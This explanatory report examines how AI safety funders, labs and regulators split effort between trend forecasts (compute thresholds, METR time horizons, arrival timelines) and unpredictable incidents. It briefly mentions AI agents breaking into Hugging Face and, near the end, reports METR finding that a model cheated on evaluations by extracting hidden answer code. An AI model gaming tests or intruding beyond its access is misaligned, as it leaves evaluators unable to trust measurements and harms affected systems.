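# Dividing AI safety effort between forecastable trends and unforecastable events

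## Planning on trends and preparing for events

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Governments and the laboratories that build the most capable systems do some of this work, and foundations and other donors pay for research elsewhere. All of them have to divide limited money, staff and attention between developments people can forecast with fair confidence and events whose timing nobody can predict.

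A *trend-based plan* takes its timing or size from extrapolating a measured series. An *event-robust preparation* is a measure that is useful whichever disruptive event comes and whenever it comes. Suppose a laboratory has money for ten more people. It could hire ten evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities before release, because its forecast of next year's models implies longer and harder tests. Or it could hire ten people for a team on call around the clock, with the authority to shut systems down, to prepare for an incident of unknown kind and date, such as OpenAI's own agents breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Each post given to one group is unavailable to the other. Foundations face the same trade-off with their grants, and legislatures with their time, since a committee that spends its session on rules for next year's models can't spend it on emergency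 powers.

People disagree about how much this drawback should matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, sets out both sides. Supporters of early preparation argue that being caught unprepared does far more harm than preparing too soon, because expertise and testing capacity keep their value even if very powerful AI arrives only in 2050. Critics reply that resources devoted to speculative scenarios are unavailable for present problems, and that the same reasoning could justify any further safety spending, because anyone can point to a possible catastrophe. According to the study, language models did the primary drafting while researchers directed and checked the work. This report uses the study more as a summary of the field's arguments than as new evidence.

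### Why totals are easier to forecast than incidents

Road deaths show how a yearly total can be predictable when the individual events are not. In 2019, 1,752 people died on the roads of Great Britain, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2020), compared with 1,754 in 2012. A forecast that 2019 would repeat the 1,784 deaths of 2018 would have been wrong by 32, or about 2%. Yet nobody could have predicted any particular crash. At 4.87 deaths per billion vehicle miles, the forecast for a particular journey is a chance of death of roughly one in 200 million for each mile, which does not show where an ambulance will be needed on a given night.

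When a total adds up *n* independent contributions, each with average μ and standard deviation σ (its typical distance from the average), the total averages *n*μ, but its standard deviation is only σ√*n*, because high and low contributions partly cancel. As a fraction of the average total, the standard deviation is σ/(μ√*n*), so a hundred times as many contributions give a tenth of the relative error. For a count of rare, independent events, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the expected count. With 1,750 expected deaths, that is about 42, or 2.4%, so the change of 32 between 2018 and 2019 is well within the variation expected by chance. A single crash, board decision, engineer's mistake or discovery has no other contributions to cancel against.

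But averaging only works on contributions that vary independently. If every pair has a correlation ρ, the relative spread levels off at (σ/μ)√ρ as *n* grows, instead of shrinking towards zero. A shared cause, such as the pandemic, can produce this kind of correlation. Deaths fell 17% in one year, to 1,460, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* for 2020. That drop of 292 is about seven of the standard deviations just calculated.

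A forecast can also fail more slowly, when the underlying rate changes. Deaths fell from 3,221 in 2004 to 1,754 in 2012, and a planner who extended that percentage decline would have forecast about 1,030 for 2019. A large *n* protects a forecast from noise among the contributions, but not from a change in whatever drives them all.

### Compute, time horizons and timelines

*Training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is the AI series most like road deaths. It depends on many chip purchases, power contracts and building projects, which firms cannot start or abandon quickly. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends as a highly robust signal and specific arrival dates as a weak one. They rate signals on consistency and independence, which is a lower bar than predictive accuracy, and they add that compute is necessary but not sufficient for capability.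 The comparison with road deaths is also imperfect because only a few laboratories train the largest models, so one firm's decision to delay a training run can show up in the series, while one driver's caution has no visible effect on total road deaths.

The *time horizon* is closer to what evaluators need. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR, the evaluation organisation that made that measurement, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). That figure predates a downward correction to METR's recent time-horizon values.

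The gap between those rates matters a lot for a hiring plan, because someone has to write and grade test tasks as long as the model's horizon. If a model starts with a four-hour horizon, a year of seven-month doublings raises it to about 13 hours, less than two working days. A year of 89-day doublings raises it to about 69 hours, more than eight working days. Both figures extrapolate the same kind of measurement, but from different periods.

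A *timeline* is a probability distribution over when AI of a stated capability will arrive. One such capability is *transformative AI*, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, perhaps by doubling the rate of technological progress. Timelines differ from compute trends, though people often quote them together, because an arrival date belongs to a single event, with no set of similar events to average over. Nobody has a track record of predicting that event, since it has not happened. Pooling many forecasts cancels forecasters' individual quirks but not the errors they share. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, so the correlation problem applies here too.

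The answers also depend heavily on the question. In the expert survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey only a year before. The same survey's median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. A trend-based plan that takes its date from a timeline therefore has much weaker support than one that takes its size from compute, even though both look like extrapolation on a chart.

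### Predicting first, or preparing for a range

The textbook way to use a forecast is to *predict, then act*. A planner lists the possible futures, gives each a probability, estimates how well each option would do in each, and picks the option with the best average. Suppose that, for the laboratory with ten posts, ten evaluators are worth 10 in a year without a serious incident and 2 in a year with one, while the on-call team is worth 4 without an incident and 9 with one. If *p* is the probability of an incident, the evaluators are worth 10 − 8*p* on average and the on-call team 4 + 5*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 6/13, about 46%. A manager who puts the risk at 30% should therefore hire evaluators, and one who puts it at 60% should staff the on-call team.

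When everyone's estimate falls on the same side of 46%, the method works and a more sophisticated one is unnecessary. Lempert and Miro say more generally, in the planners' training video *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)*, that predict-then-act methods do well when uncertainties are small and can break down when they are deep. Uncertainty is *deep* when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that would yield them. The definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement over how to value the outcomes.

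People disagree about how to model AI's development, what probabilities to assign and how to value the outcomes. Some researchers expect present methods to scale up to human-level systems, while others expect to need a new approach. On probabilities, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which domain experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on shorter-range questions, debated existential risks. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, reports that the two groups' estimates on AI had not converged after months of debate. On values, a government official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast but weigh security against innovation differently.

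*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes two ways predict-then-act goes wrong under these conditions. The parties may end up in gridlock because they cannot agree on the assumptions the calculation needs. If they do agree on a forecast, they may be overconfident in it, and the plan fails when the future differs from what they predicted.

The alternative is a *robust strategy*, one that does acceptably well across a range of futures. If value scales with headcount in the example, five evaluators and five people on call are worth 7 in a quiet year and 5.5 in a bad one. This split isn't the best choice in either year, but its worst result is better than the worst result of either pure option, and managers who put the risk at 30% and 60% can both accept it. Defence planners similarly develop responses to plausible, consequential contingencies without first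 agreeing how likely each one is.

A robust plan gives up 3 points out of 10 in every quiet year here, and it still requires forecasting. Convergence Analysis describes one study whose 14 parameters combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. Somebody has to choose which of them to plan for, and that means judging how likely they are. Convergence Analysis accepts this, and presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting that helps identify which questions are worth forecasting. That seems right, because if a plan does well in some futures and badly in others, the useful forecast is which of the two kinds to expect.

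### Measures that do both

Sarma and colleagues divide policies differently from the example of the ten posts. "Timeline-contingent" strategies make sense only if AI arrives early, or only if it arrives late. "Robust-across-scenarios" investments are worth making either way, and include technical expertise, the tracking of capability trends and forums for international coordination. They also include the capacity to evaluate AI systems, although evaluators were the trend-based half of the example.

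Both descriptions are correct, because they pick out different parts of the same measure. One way to separate the parts is to ask what would still be useful without the forecast. General skill at probing a model would be, and after an incident the same people could work out what the model did and whether it could do it again. The number of posts, the hiring date and the stock of 69-hour test tasks all depend on the forecast, since they came from the extrapolation. An on-call team also relies partly on trends, because its manager needs at least a rough idea of how often incidents happen and how long they last. Similarly, an ambulance service can size its fleet from annual totals while keeping crews on standby because it does not know where the next crash will be. Few measures address only trends or only events, so the split between the two is a matter of degree, and an organisation can often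 shift it by changing how it hires or trains, without moving money between departments.

A preparation that would help whenever an event comes is useful only once it exists, and some take years to build. Better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes would help after many kinds of economic shock, but they first need long legislative and administrative work. Sarma and colleagues concede that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. So even the choice of event-robust preparations depends a little on timelines, because of how long each one takes to set up.

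### Who has to choose

*Laboratories* are the fastest of the three actors. A laboratory usually sees a model's behaviour before anyone else and can stop its own training run the same day, but it has authority only over its own systems. It can commit in advance through a published safety policy. Mengesha finds that such policies contain firm promises to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, but little about how a laboratory would coordinate with others once prevention has failed. A company also makes these promises to itself and can rewrite them. Anthropic's policy, for example, allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a capability threshold without them.

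Governments can compel every developer in their jurisdiction and can spend more than any donor. They act more slowly, at least when they need a new law, but a statute is harder to drop than a company policy. They also need access to models before release to learn of a dangerous capability in time.

*Funders* can move money quickly and can either promise it for years or keep it uncommitted. They have no power to stop anything.

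None of these actors has authority everywhere, and this affects what each has reason to pay for. Mengesha argues that standby capacity benefits many parties while its cost falls on whoever maintains it, so each has a motive to leave it to the others. If he is right, three splits that each look sensible to the actor making them could together produce too little event-robust preparation. His case is mostly theoretical. The experimental evidence he cites comes from games about climate thresholds, in which players stopped cooperating when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay.

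The laboratory with ten posts to fill therefore has four questions to settle, and a foundation or a ministry faces the same ones with different powers. How far should it trust the data series behind its hiring plan, when a change of baseline moves the answer from 13 hours to 69? How much harm would an on-call team prevent that the evaluators could not? Should it fill every post now or hold some back, given that keeping a choice open has value, which economists call option value? And what rule should its managers use to decide if they still disagree about the chance of an incident after hearing each other out? One candidate is robust decision making, which tests plans against many simulated futures.

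## Plans keyed to compute thresholds and timelines

Legislators who want rules for next year's models have to write them before those models exist and can be tested. They can still attach duties to a specified amount of training compute, called a *compute threshold*, because developers plan their largest training runs carefully and know roughly how much compute each will take. Many foundations and researchers instead plan around a date, asking whether a project will produce useful results before transformative AI arrives. Both approaches are based on trends, but the first depends on the data series for training compute and the second on a timeline for transformative AI.

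### From operations to legal duties

The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one NVIDIA A100, a chip widely used for AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, 4,000 A100s would take about three months to reach the threshold. In practice they would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed.

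A developer can also estimate the figure from the design before training starts. The usual rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^25 operations.

The Act's Recital 111, which Heim and Koessler quote, counts computing used before deployment, including for *pre-training* (the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text), *fine-tuning* (later training that adapts its behaviour) and generating synthetic training data. It does not count the computing a model uses to answer customers after release.

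A developer whose model passes 10^25 operations of training compute must notify the European Commission within two weeks. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the two weeks can also start when the developer learns that the model will pass the threshold, which may be before training ends. The developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no "systemic risk", the EU AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold.

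According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those duties are to evaluate the model (including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, although it says it prefers to start with technical talks with developers.

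The 10^25 threshold creates a presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. The Commission says the criteria include tested capabilities, number of users and access to tools. A firm that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also set a lower threshold of 10^23, which helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, and so whether its developer owes the lighter duties on documentation and copyright.

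Amendments in the summer of 2026 did not change the main compute threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, still lists it as 10^25. The same article requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 training operations. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, counts a developer's later fine-tuning toward that total as well as the original training run. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

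### How fast a fixed line fills up

If the compute of the largest training runs multiplies by *g* every year, it grows tenfold in ln 10 / ln *g* years. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that rate, the frontier moves from 10^25 to 10^26 in ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.43 years, or about 17 months. At the fourfold rate that Heim and Koessler use, it takes 20 months. If a legislature sets a threshold at the frontier and growth continues at the faster rate, the largest runs will use a hundred times the threshold in under three years.

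Smaller developers reach compute thresholds later, as computing prices fall. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million, based on a rental price they call rather optimistic. They report that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles roughly every 2.1 years. If that continued, the run would cost about $3.5 million after two years and $1.75 million after four.

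Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each compute threshold. They start from total AI compute, which they consider relatively simple to forecast, and work down to individual models. They assume that total compute grows about 4.1 times a year, a weighted average of a 3.4-fold forecast and a 6.3-fold historical rate, with three times as much weight on the lower figure. They allocate 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

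Kumar and Manning next divide this training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, the models in each size band together used roughly ten times as much compute as those in the band a tenth as large. They assume that this pattern will continue, and that the year's largest run will use between 5% and 50% of all training compute. They fill each band with simulated models until its compute runs out, and repeat this 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecasts, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

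| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 by year's end | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Models above 10^26 by year's end | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Models above 10^27 by year's end | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 31 (23–39) | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

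The number of new models each year matters most to a regulator, because somebody has to read each one's notification and check its evaluations. The median forecast adds 22 models above 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028, so an office with a fixed number of staff per new model would have to more than double in three years. At the 95th percentile, the additions rise from 37 to 105. This is a trend-based hiring plan, like the laboratory's ten evaluators, with a wide margin of error.

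The last row of the table shows that if the law applied only to models within a factor of ten of the largest so far, the number of new models covered would stay at about 15 a year. But a model doesn't become less able to help someone build a weapon when another company trains a larger model. Kumar and Manning therefore say the choice depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being near the frontier.

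There is little evidence on how accurate the forecast has been. In April 2025, the month Kumar and Manning published, the research group Epoch AI had counted about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Six of the 30 had appeared in the previous two months. At that pace, there would have been about 55 by the end of the year, within the forecast range of 32 to 64. Kumar and Manning also used their model to estimate counts for past years, and every actual count from 2020 to 2023 fell within its 90% range. But this is a weaker test because they had fitted the model to data from those years.

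The forecast for 2026 is harder to check because the leading developers do not publish the training compute of their closed models. Without public estimates for the 2026 releases, outsiders cannot tell whether 77 is about right. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which could eventually provide an official count, but it would cover a slightly different set of models. For example, Kumar and Manning's figures include models available only in China and leave out modified versions of existing models. Their database also lists only notable models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high.

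### The case for a crude filter

Everyone in this debate accepts that training compute is at best an indirect measure of danger. Heim and Koessler describe three correlations that connect compute to risk. More compute tends to lower a model's *loss* (its error in predicting data), lower loss tends to come with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk. Each correlation is loose, so compute is a very crude proxy for risk.

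Proponents defend compute thresholds as practical for regulators. Compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training, when there is still time to secure the model against theft. Cloud companies can verify it without seeing the model's design or data. It is also hard to game, since a developer that cuts compute while keeping the same methods will generally get a weaker model. A benchmark score has none of these advantages before training, and a developer may be able to lower the score without making the model much less capable.

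From this they conclude that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more reversible the duties attached to it should be. Crossing a compute threshold should require a developer to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results should then determine which safeguards it needs. EU law already treats large websites this way. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess its risks, even though reaching that number doesn't in itself make it dangerous.

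Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute is too poor a proxy even for this. She notes that none of the policies justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers have a bad record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Better data and training methods also let small models outperform large ones. Aya 23 8B easily beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. That comparison slightly overstates her case, because compute depends on the amount of training data as well as on parameters, but the trend she describes is real. She adds that some known harms, such as leaking private training data, already occur in models far below either threshold.

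Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one set each year at a percentile of that year's models, and would combine compute with several measures of performance in a risk index. The index would probably track risk better. But developers can't measure performance until they have trained the model, so using the index would mean losing the early warning that is compute's main advantage.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that regulators should update thresholds and add other measures, and her examples count most against a law that uses compute to decide which models are safe. The European system mostly uses compute to decide which models to examine, and the Commission can designate others individually. Part of her objection is still serious, because the Commission must first notice a dangerous model below the threshold, and developers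 don't have to report a model merely because it might be dangerous.

### Compute spent after pre-training

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute toward thresholds, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it. The largest addition they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was 14%. Their recommendation was reasonable in 2024, but developers soon found profitable uses for their chips besides pre-training.

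In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering. Its scores on a hard mathematics test rose when OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and when the model used more compute on each question. Compute used to produce answers is called *inference* compute, and Ord argues that its growth could break the approach of regulating by training compute.

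He offers a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute. If a model is trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, and a user gives it 10,000 times the usual inference compute, its effective scale is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8 orders of magnitude. It then performs roughly like a model trained with 10^27 operations, but its developer does not have to notify because its training compute is still below the threshold.

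Extra inference compute helps most where someone can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming, and many methods stop improving beyond a certain amount. It is also expensive, since the user pays for it again on every question. That expense would deter anyone from running millions of copies this way, but not a well-funded attacker who needs only a few very good answers.

Adding inference compute to the total would not easily fix the problem, because the total would then depend on how each customer uses the model, which the developer cannot know at release. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps at 10^24, for models trained in ways that let them benefit from heavy inference. He concedes that this would be more complicated and leave fewer clear boundaries.

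The effect on the law also depends on how the laboratory uses the compute. Recital 111 counts the operations if the laboratory runs a reasoning model for months to write training data for the next model, but not if it sells them to customers. The European definition is therefore better than the pre-training-only count that Heim and Koessler preferred, though it still excludes all compute used after release.

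A company's newest model may not be the one trained with the most compute. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. A regulator ranking the two by compute would probably have placed GPT-4.5 higher, although it is generally the weaker model. Kumar and Manning's method, which assigns ever more compute to ever larger models, doesn't account for a company choosing to train a newer model with less compute.

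Revenue is one alternative to compute, and California's $500 million test already combines the two. Accountants audit revenue, and it does not depend on how a laboratory divides its chips between training and inference. A revenue test also exempts small firms. However, a well-funded new company could train a very capable model before selling anything, and the test would not cover it until at least the following year's accounts.

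### Matching projects to arrival dates

To judge whether a research grant will produce results in time, funders usually consider how long the project needs and how likely transformative AI is to arrive first. A training-compute threshold such as 10^25 FLOP doesn't help them choose between grants.

Suppose a project is worth *V* if it has its impact before transformative AI arrives and nothing otherwise. If *F*(*T*) is the probability of arrival within the *T* years the project needs, its expected value is *V* × (1 − *F*(*T*)). Ord's 2026 essay for Forethought, *Broad Timelines*, applies this to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years from planning to real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book's expected value is about 80% of *V*. He once thought it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument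 too much weight.

The essay's main claim is that planners should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people have disagreed for years, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong. Many of those people have broad forecasts themselves, which tends to get lost when others quote them.

Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure among those who expect AI to advance very soon. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He considers 2028 the most likely single year but gives only a 27% chance that such AI will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord forecasts the arrival of transformative AI that could also take over the world if its goals were wrong. His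 median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away.

Kokotajlo's forecast gives 28% to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to all later terms. A government that planned only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. Ord warns officials against two other mistakes. One is to pick whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance of an eruption because it is also credible that the volcano won't erupt. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably not happen until the events are under way.

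We can also use these forecasts to calculate how much better a slow project must be to justify the wait. By Ord's numbers, a three-year project keeps about 90% of its value and a five-year project 80%, so the slower one is the better choice if it would be worth at least 12.5% more when it succeeds. By Kokotajlo's, a project that pays off by 2028 keeps 73% and one that pays off by 2030 keeps 50%, so the later one has to be worth about 46% more. Even that is not a very high bar, since Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

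This is a reason to keep funding slow work such as founding a research field, training students or building an organisation. These projects can also compound. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities. It had over 10,000 members 17 years later.

However, AI safety is likely to be more neglected now than it will be later, so work done now may count for more. Ord thinks this sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late. He also favors *hedging*, which means giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would warrant, because the world would be least prepared if AI came early.

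How much more to spend on preparing for early AI depends partly on how much more good the effort would do in that case, which a timeline doesn't estimate. Suppose a funder accepts Kokotajlo's 28% for the current term, and believes that a given effort would do three times as much good if AI arrives in that term as if it arrives later. If it divides its money in proportion to probability times effect, the early case gets a weight of 0.28 × 3 = 0.84 and the later ones 0.72. So 54% of the money goes to a case that the funder considers unlikely. If the effect were the same in every case, the share would be 28%. Two funders with the same timeline can therefore reasonably divide their money this differently because they disagree about the effect.

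Ord thinks governments, civil society and academics should do more to hedge against early arrival. But he thinks people who already work on making the transition to advanced AI go well are hedging strongly, and may even be betting on an early date. He is unsure, because it is hard to see how all their work is divided. By the arithmetic above, we couldn't tell from a large share of work aimed at early arrival whether they are betting or hedging, unless we also knew how much more they think they can achieve if AI arrives early.

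He also argues that if timelines are long, a project can finish well before transformative AI arrives and still fail because it was designed for the politics or companies of 2026. By 2035 the leading AI companies may be different, China may have overtaken the West in making chips, and mass unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI regulation. The formula leaves out this risk, which is a reason to favour general skills and institutions over schemes that depend on particular people in power.

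### Lead time and a common schedule

Both kinds of plan give people time to prepare. A developer that expects to pass 10^25 FLOP knows before training that it will need evaluators and stronger security, and the Commission can learn about the model before its release. A funder that wants a mature research field by the mid-2030s can work backwards and see that it has to start now.

Thresholds also give companies and regulators a shared schedule. The European duties began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement following a year later, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Companies and regulators can therefore hire for the same dates without agreeing about how dangerous AI is. Timelines are less useful for this kind of coordination, as the eight-year gap between Kokotajlo's and Ord's medians suggests, even allowing for their different definitions. A forecast date can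 also do harm if people treat it as a promise. Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole field when 2027 passes without the events of *AI 2027*, although the scenario was meant as an illustration.

The value of this lead time depends on assumptions that can fail separately. A compute threshold works only while the compute developers use before release helps identify dangerous models. A regulator that bases its hiring on Kumar and Manning's table also relies on total compute growing at about the assumed rate and on developers dividing it among models as they did before 2024. The funder of a five-year project relies on a roughly correct estimate of the chance of arrival within those five years. If the estimate is 20% but the true chance is 50%, the project keeps half its value instead of four-fifths.

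## When confidence in a trend is misplaced

A hiring plan can still work if the forecast behind it is slightly wrong. If a laboratory recruits evaluators because it expects models to complete 69-hour tasks next year, and the figure turns out to be 50 hours, the evaluators will still have plenty to do. The plan may fail if the figure turns out to be 13 hours, or if nobody can measure it. A planner therefore needs a rough estimate of how large the error will be by the date that matters, and ways to check whether the trend measures the right thing.

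### How forecast errors grow

Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, with good and bad years around the average. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model this as a *random walk with drift*. Let *y* be the natural logarithm of the series, so that constant percentage growth becomes a straight line. Then

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

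where μ is the underlying growth rate and *n*(*t*) is that year's random shock, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *s*. The shocks are independent and they last. A bad year lowers every later value, and nothing pulls the series back to its old line.

Suppose a planner knows the last *m* yearly changes and wants a forecast *t* years ahead. The obvious estimate of μ is the average of those changes. The planner multiplies it by *t* and adds the result to today's value. This forecast can go wrong for two reasons:

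- Nobody knows the next *t* shocks. The variances of independent shocks add up, so these contribute *ts*².
- The estimate of μ includes the average of *m* past shocks, which has a variance of *s*²/*m*. Multiplying the estimate by *t* multiplies its variance by *t*², so this contributes *t*²*s*²/*m*.

Past and future shocks are independent too, so the total error variance is

*s*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

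which matches Farmer and Lafond's result. The two parts are equal when *t* = *m*. A planner who forecasts further ahead than the data goes back is mostly exposed to having the wrong growth rate.

If *s* = 0.5 and *m* = 6, the variance one year ahead is 0.25 × (1 + 1/6) ≈ 0.29, and its square root is 0.54. Since *y* is a logarithm, an error of 0.54 means the forecast is off by a factor of e^0.54, or about 1.7. Three years ahead, the variance is 0.25 × (3 + 9/6) = 1.125, and the factor is 2.9. If the planner forecasts tenfold growth over three years, growth should fall between 3.5-fold and 29-fold about two times in three.

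The three-year factor of 2.9 assumes the planner knows *s*. In practice, the planner has to estimate *s* from the same six changes, which multiplies the average squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), or 5/3 here. This raises the three-year factor to 3.9.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on historical cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and DNA sequencing. They estimated each growth rate from five yearly changes at a time, then compared 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead, with what happened. The errors grew the further ahead the forecasts reached, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that are not independent, since a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. If the series in the example behaved the same way, its three-year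 factor would be about 7, and the range around a forecast of tenfold growth would run from 1.4-fold to 69-fold.

The test may still slightly overstate the method's accuracy. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 other technologies, such as nuclear electricity, because their costs had not fallen significantly over the full record. A forecaster partway through that record would not have known to drop them.

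They also found that technologies that improve faster are noisier. On average, *s* was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement in log units, so an *s* of 0.5 corresponds to a cost falling by almost half every year. Even at its slowest published rate, METR's time horizon has grown faster than any of the 53 technologies improved. Nobody knows whether this relationship among costs also holds for the test scores of AI models, but an *s* of 0.5 could well be too low for those scores.

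The formula is most useful for turning a single forecast into a range. Using 33 years of data, Farmer and Lafond forecast that the price of solar modules would keep falling by about 10% a year, with about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013. A buyer can decide whether that risk is tolerable, which is harder to do from a trend line alone.

Getting the same forecast from a second method doesn't narrow the range of plausible outcomes much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares Moore's law, which ties improvement to the passage of time, with Wright's law, which ties it to cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, forecasts from the two laws missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

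### Where the trend line starts

The forecaster has to decide how much of the historical data to use, because the formula doesn't determine this. The three doubling times that METR (2026) published in January differ mainly in the date of the earliest model included. The last column of the table applies each one to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, whose measured horizon was 320 minutes.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth over two years | Horizon two years later |
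|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13x | about 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48x | about 250 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 295x | about 1,570 hours |

The answers are just under two 40-hour weeks, a little over six, and 39. An evaluation team could plausibly write and grade two-week tasks, but it would have to work quite differently to test for 39-week ones, and might have to stop timing people.

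Even within one window, the period since 2023, METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which means growth of anywhere from 23x to 113x over two years. The estimate also depends on the choice of test tasks. METR's earlier set gave a doubling time of 165 days over the same period, or 21x in two years. When METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new set better, but says the new set's tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

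Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors shrank as they used more years of data, up to the 16 they tried, which supports having planners use the longest window. But that finding comes from technologies with fairly stable growth rates. If something changed in 2024, the older models reflect a process that no longer operates. The new series includes only 11 models that were the best available at their release, which is too few to determine statistically which window is better.

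A planner who prefers 89 days should be able to explain what changed and why the change will last. The obvious candidate is the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. However, some of the gain may have come from moving existing compute into reinforcement learning, which a laboratory can only do until reinforcement learning takes up a large share of its budget. After that, growth might return to the slower rate. The safest approach is to work out the plan under all three windows and, if the plan changes, to treat the choice of window as a bet.

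### When the measuring instrument runs out

METR estimates a model's time horizon from how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, so it needs tasks long enough for the model to fail. In January 2026 its set had 228 tasks. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The other 26 durations were estimates. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

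OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed in June how bad this can get. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
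|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

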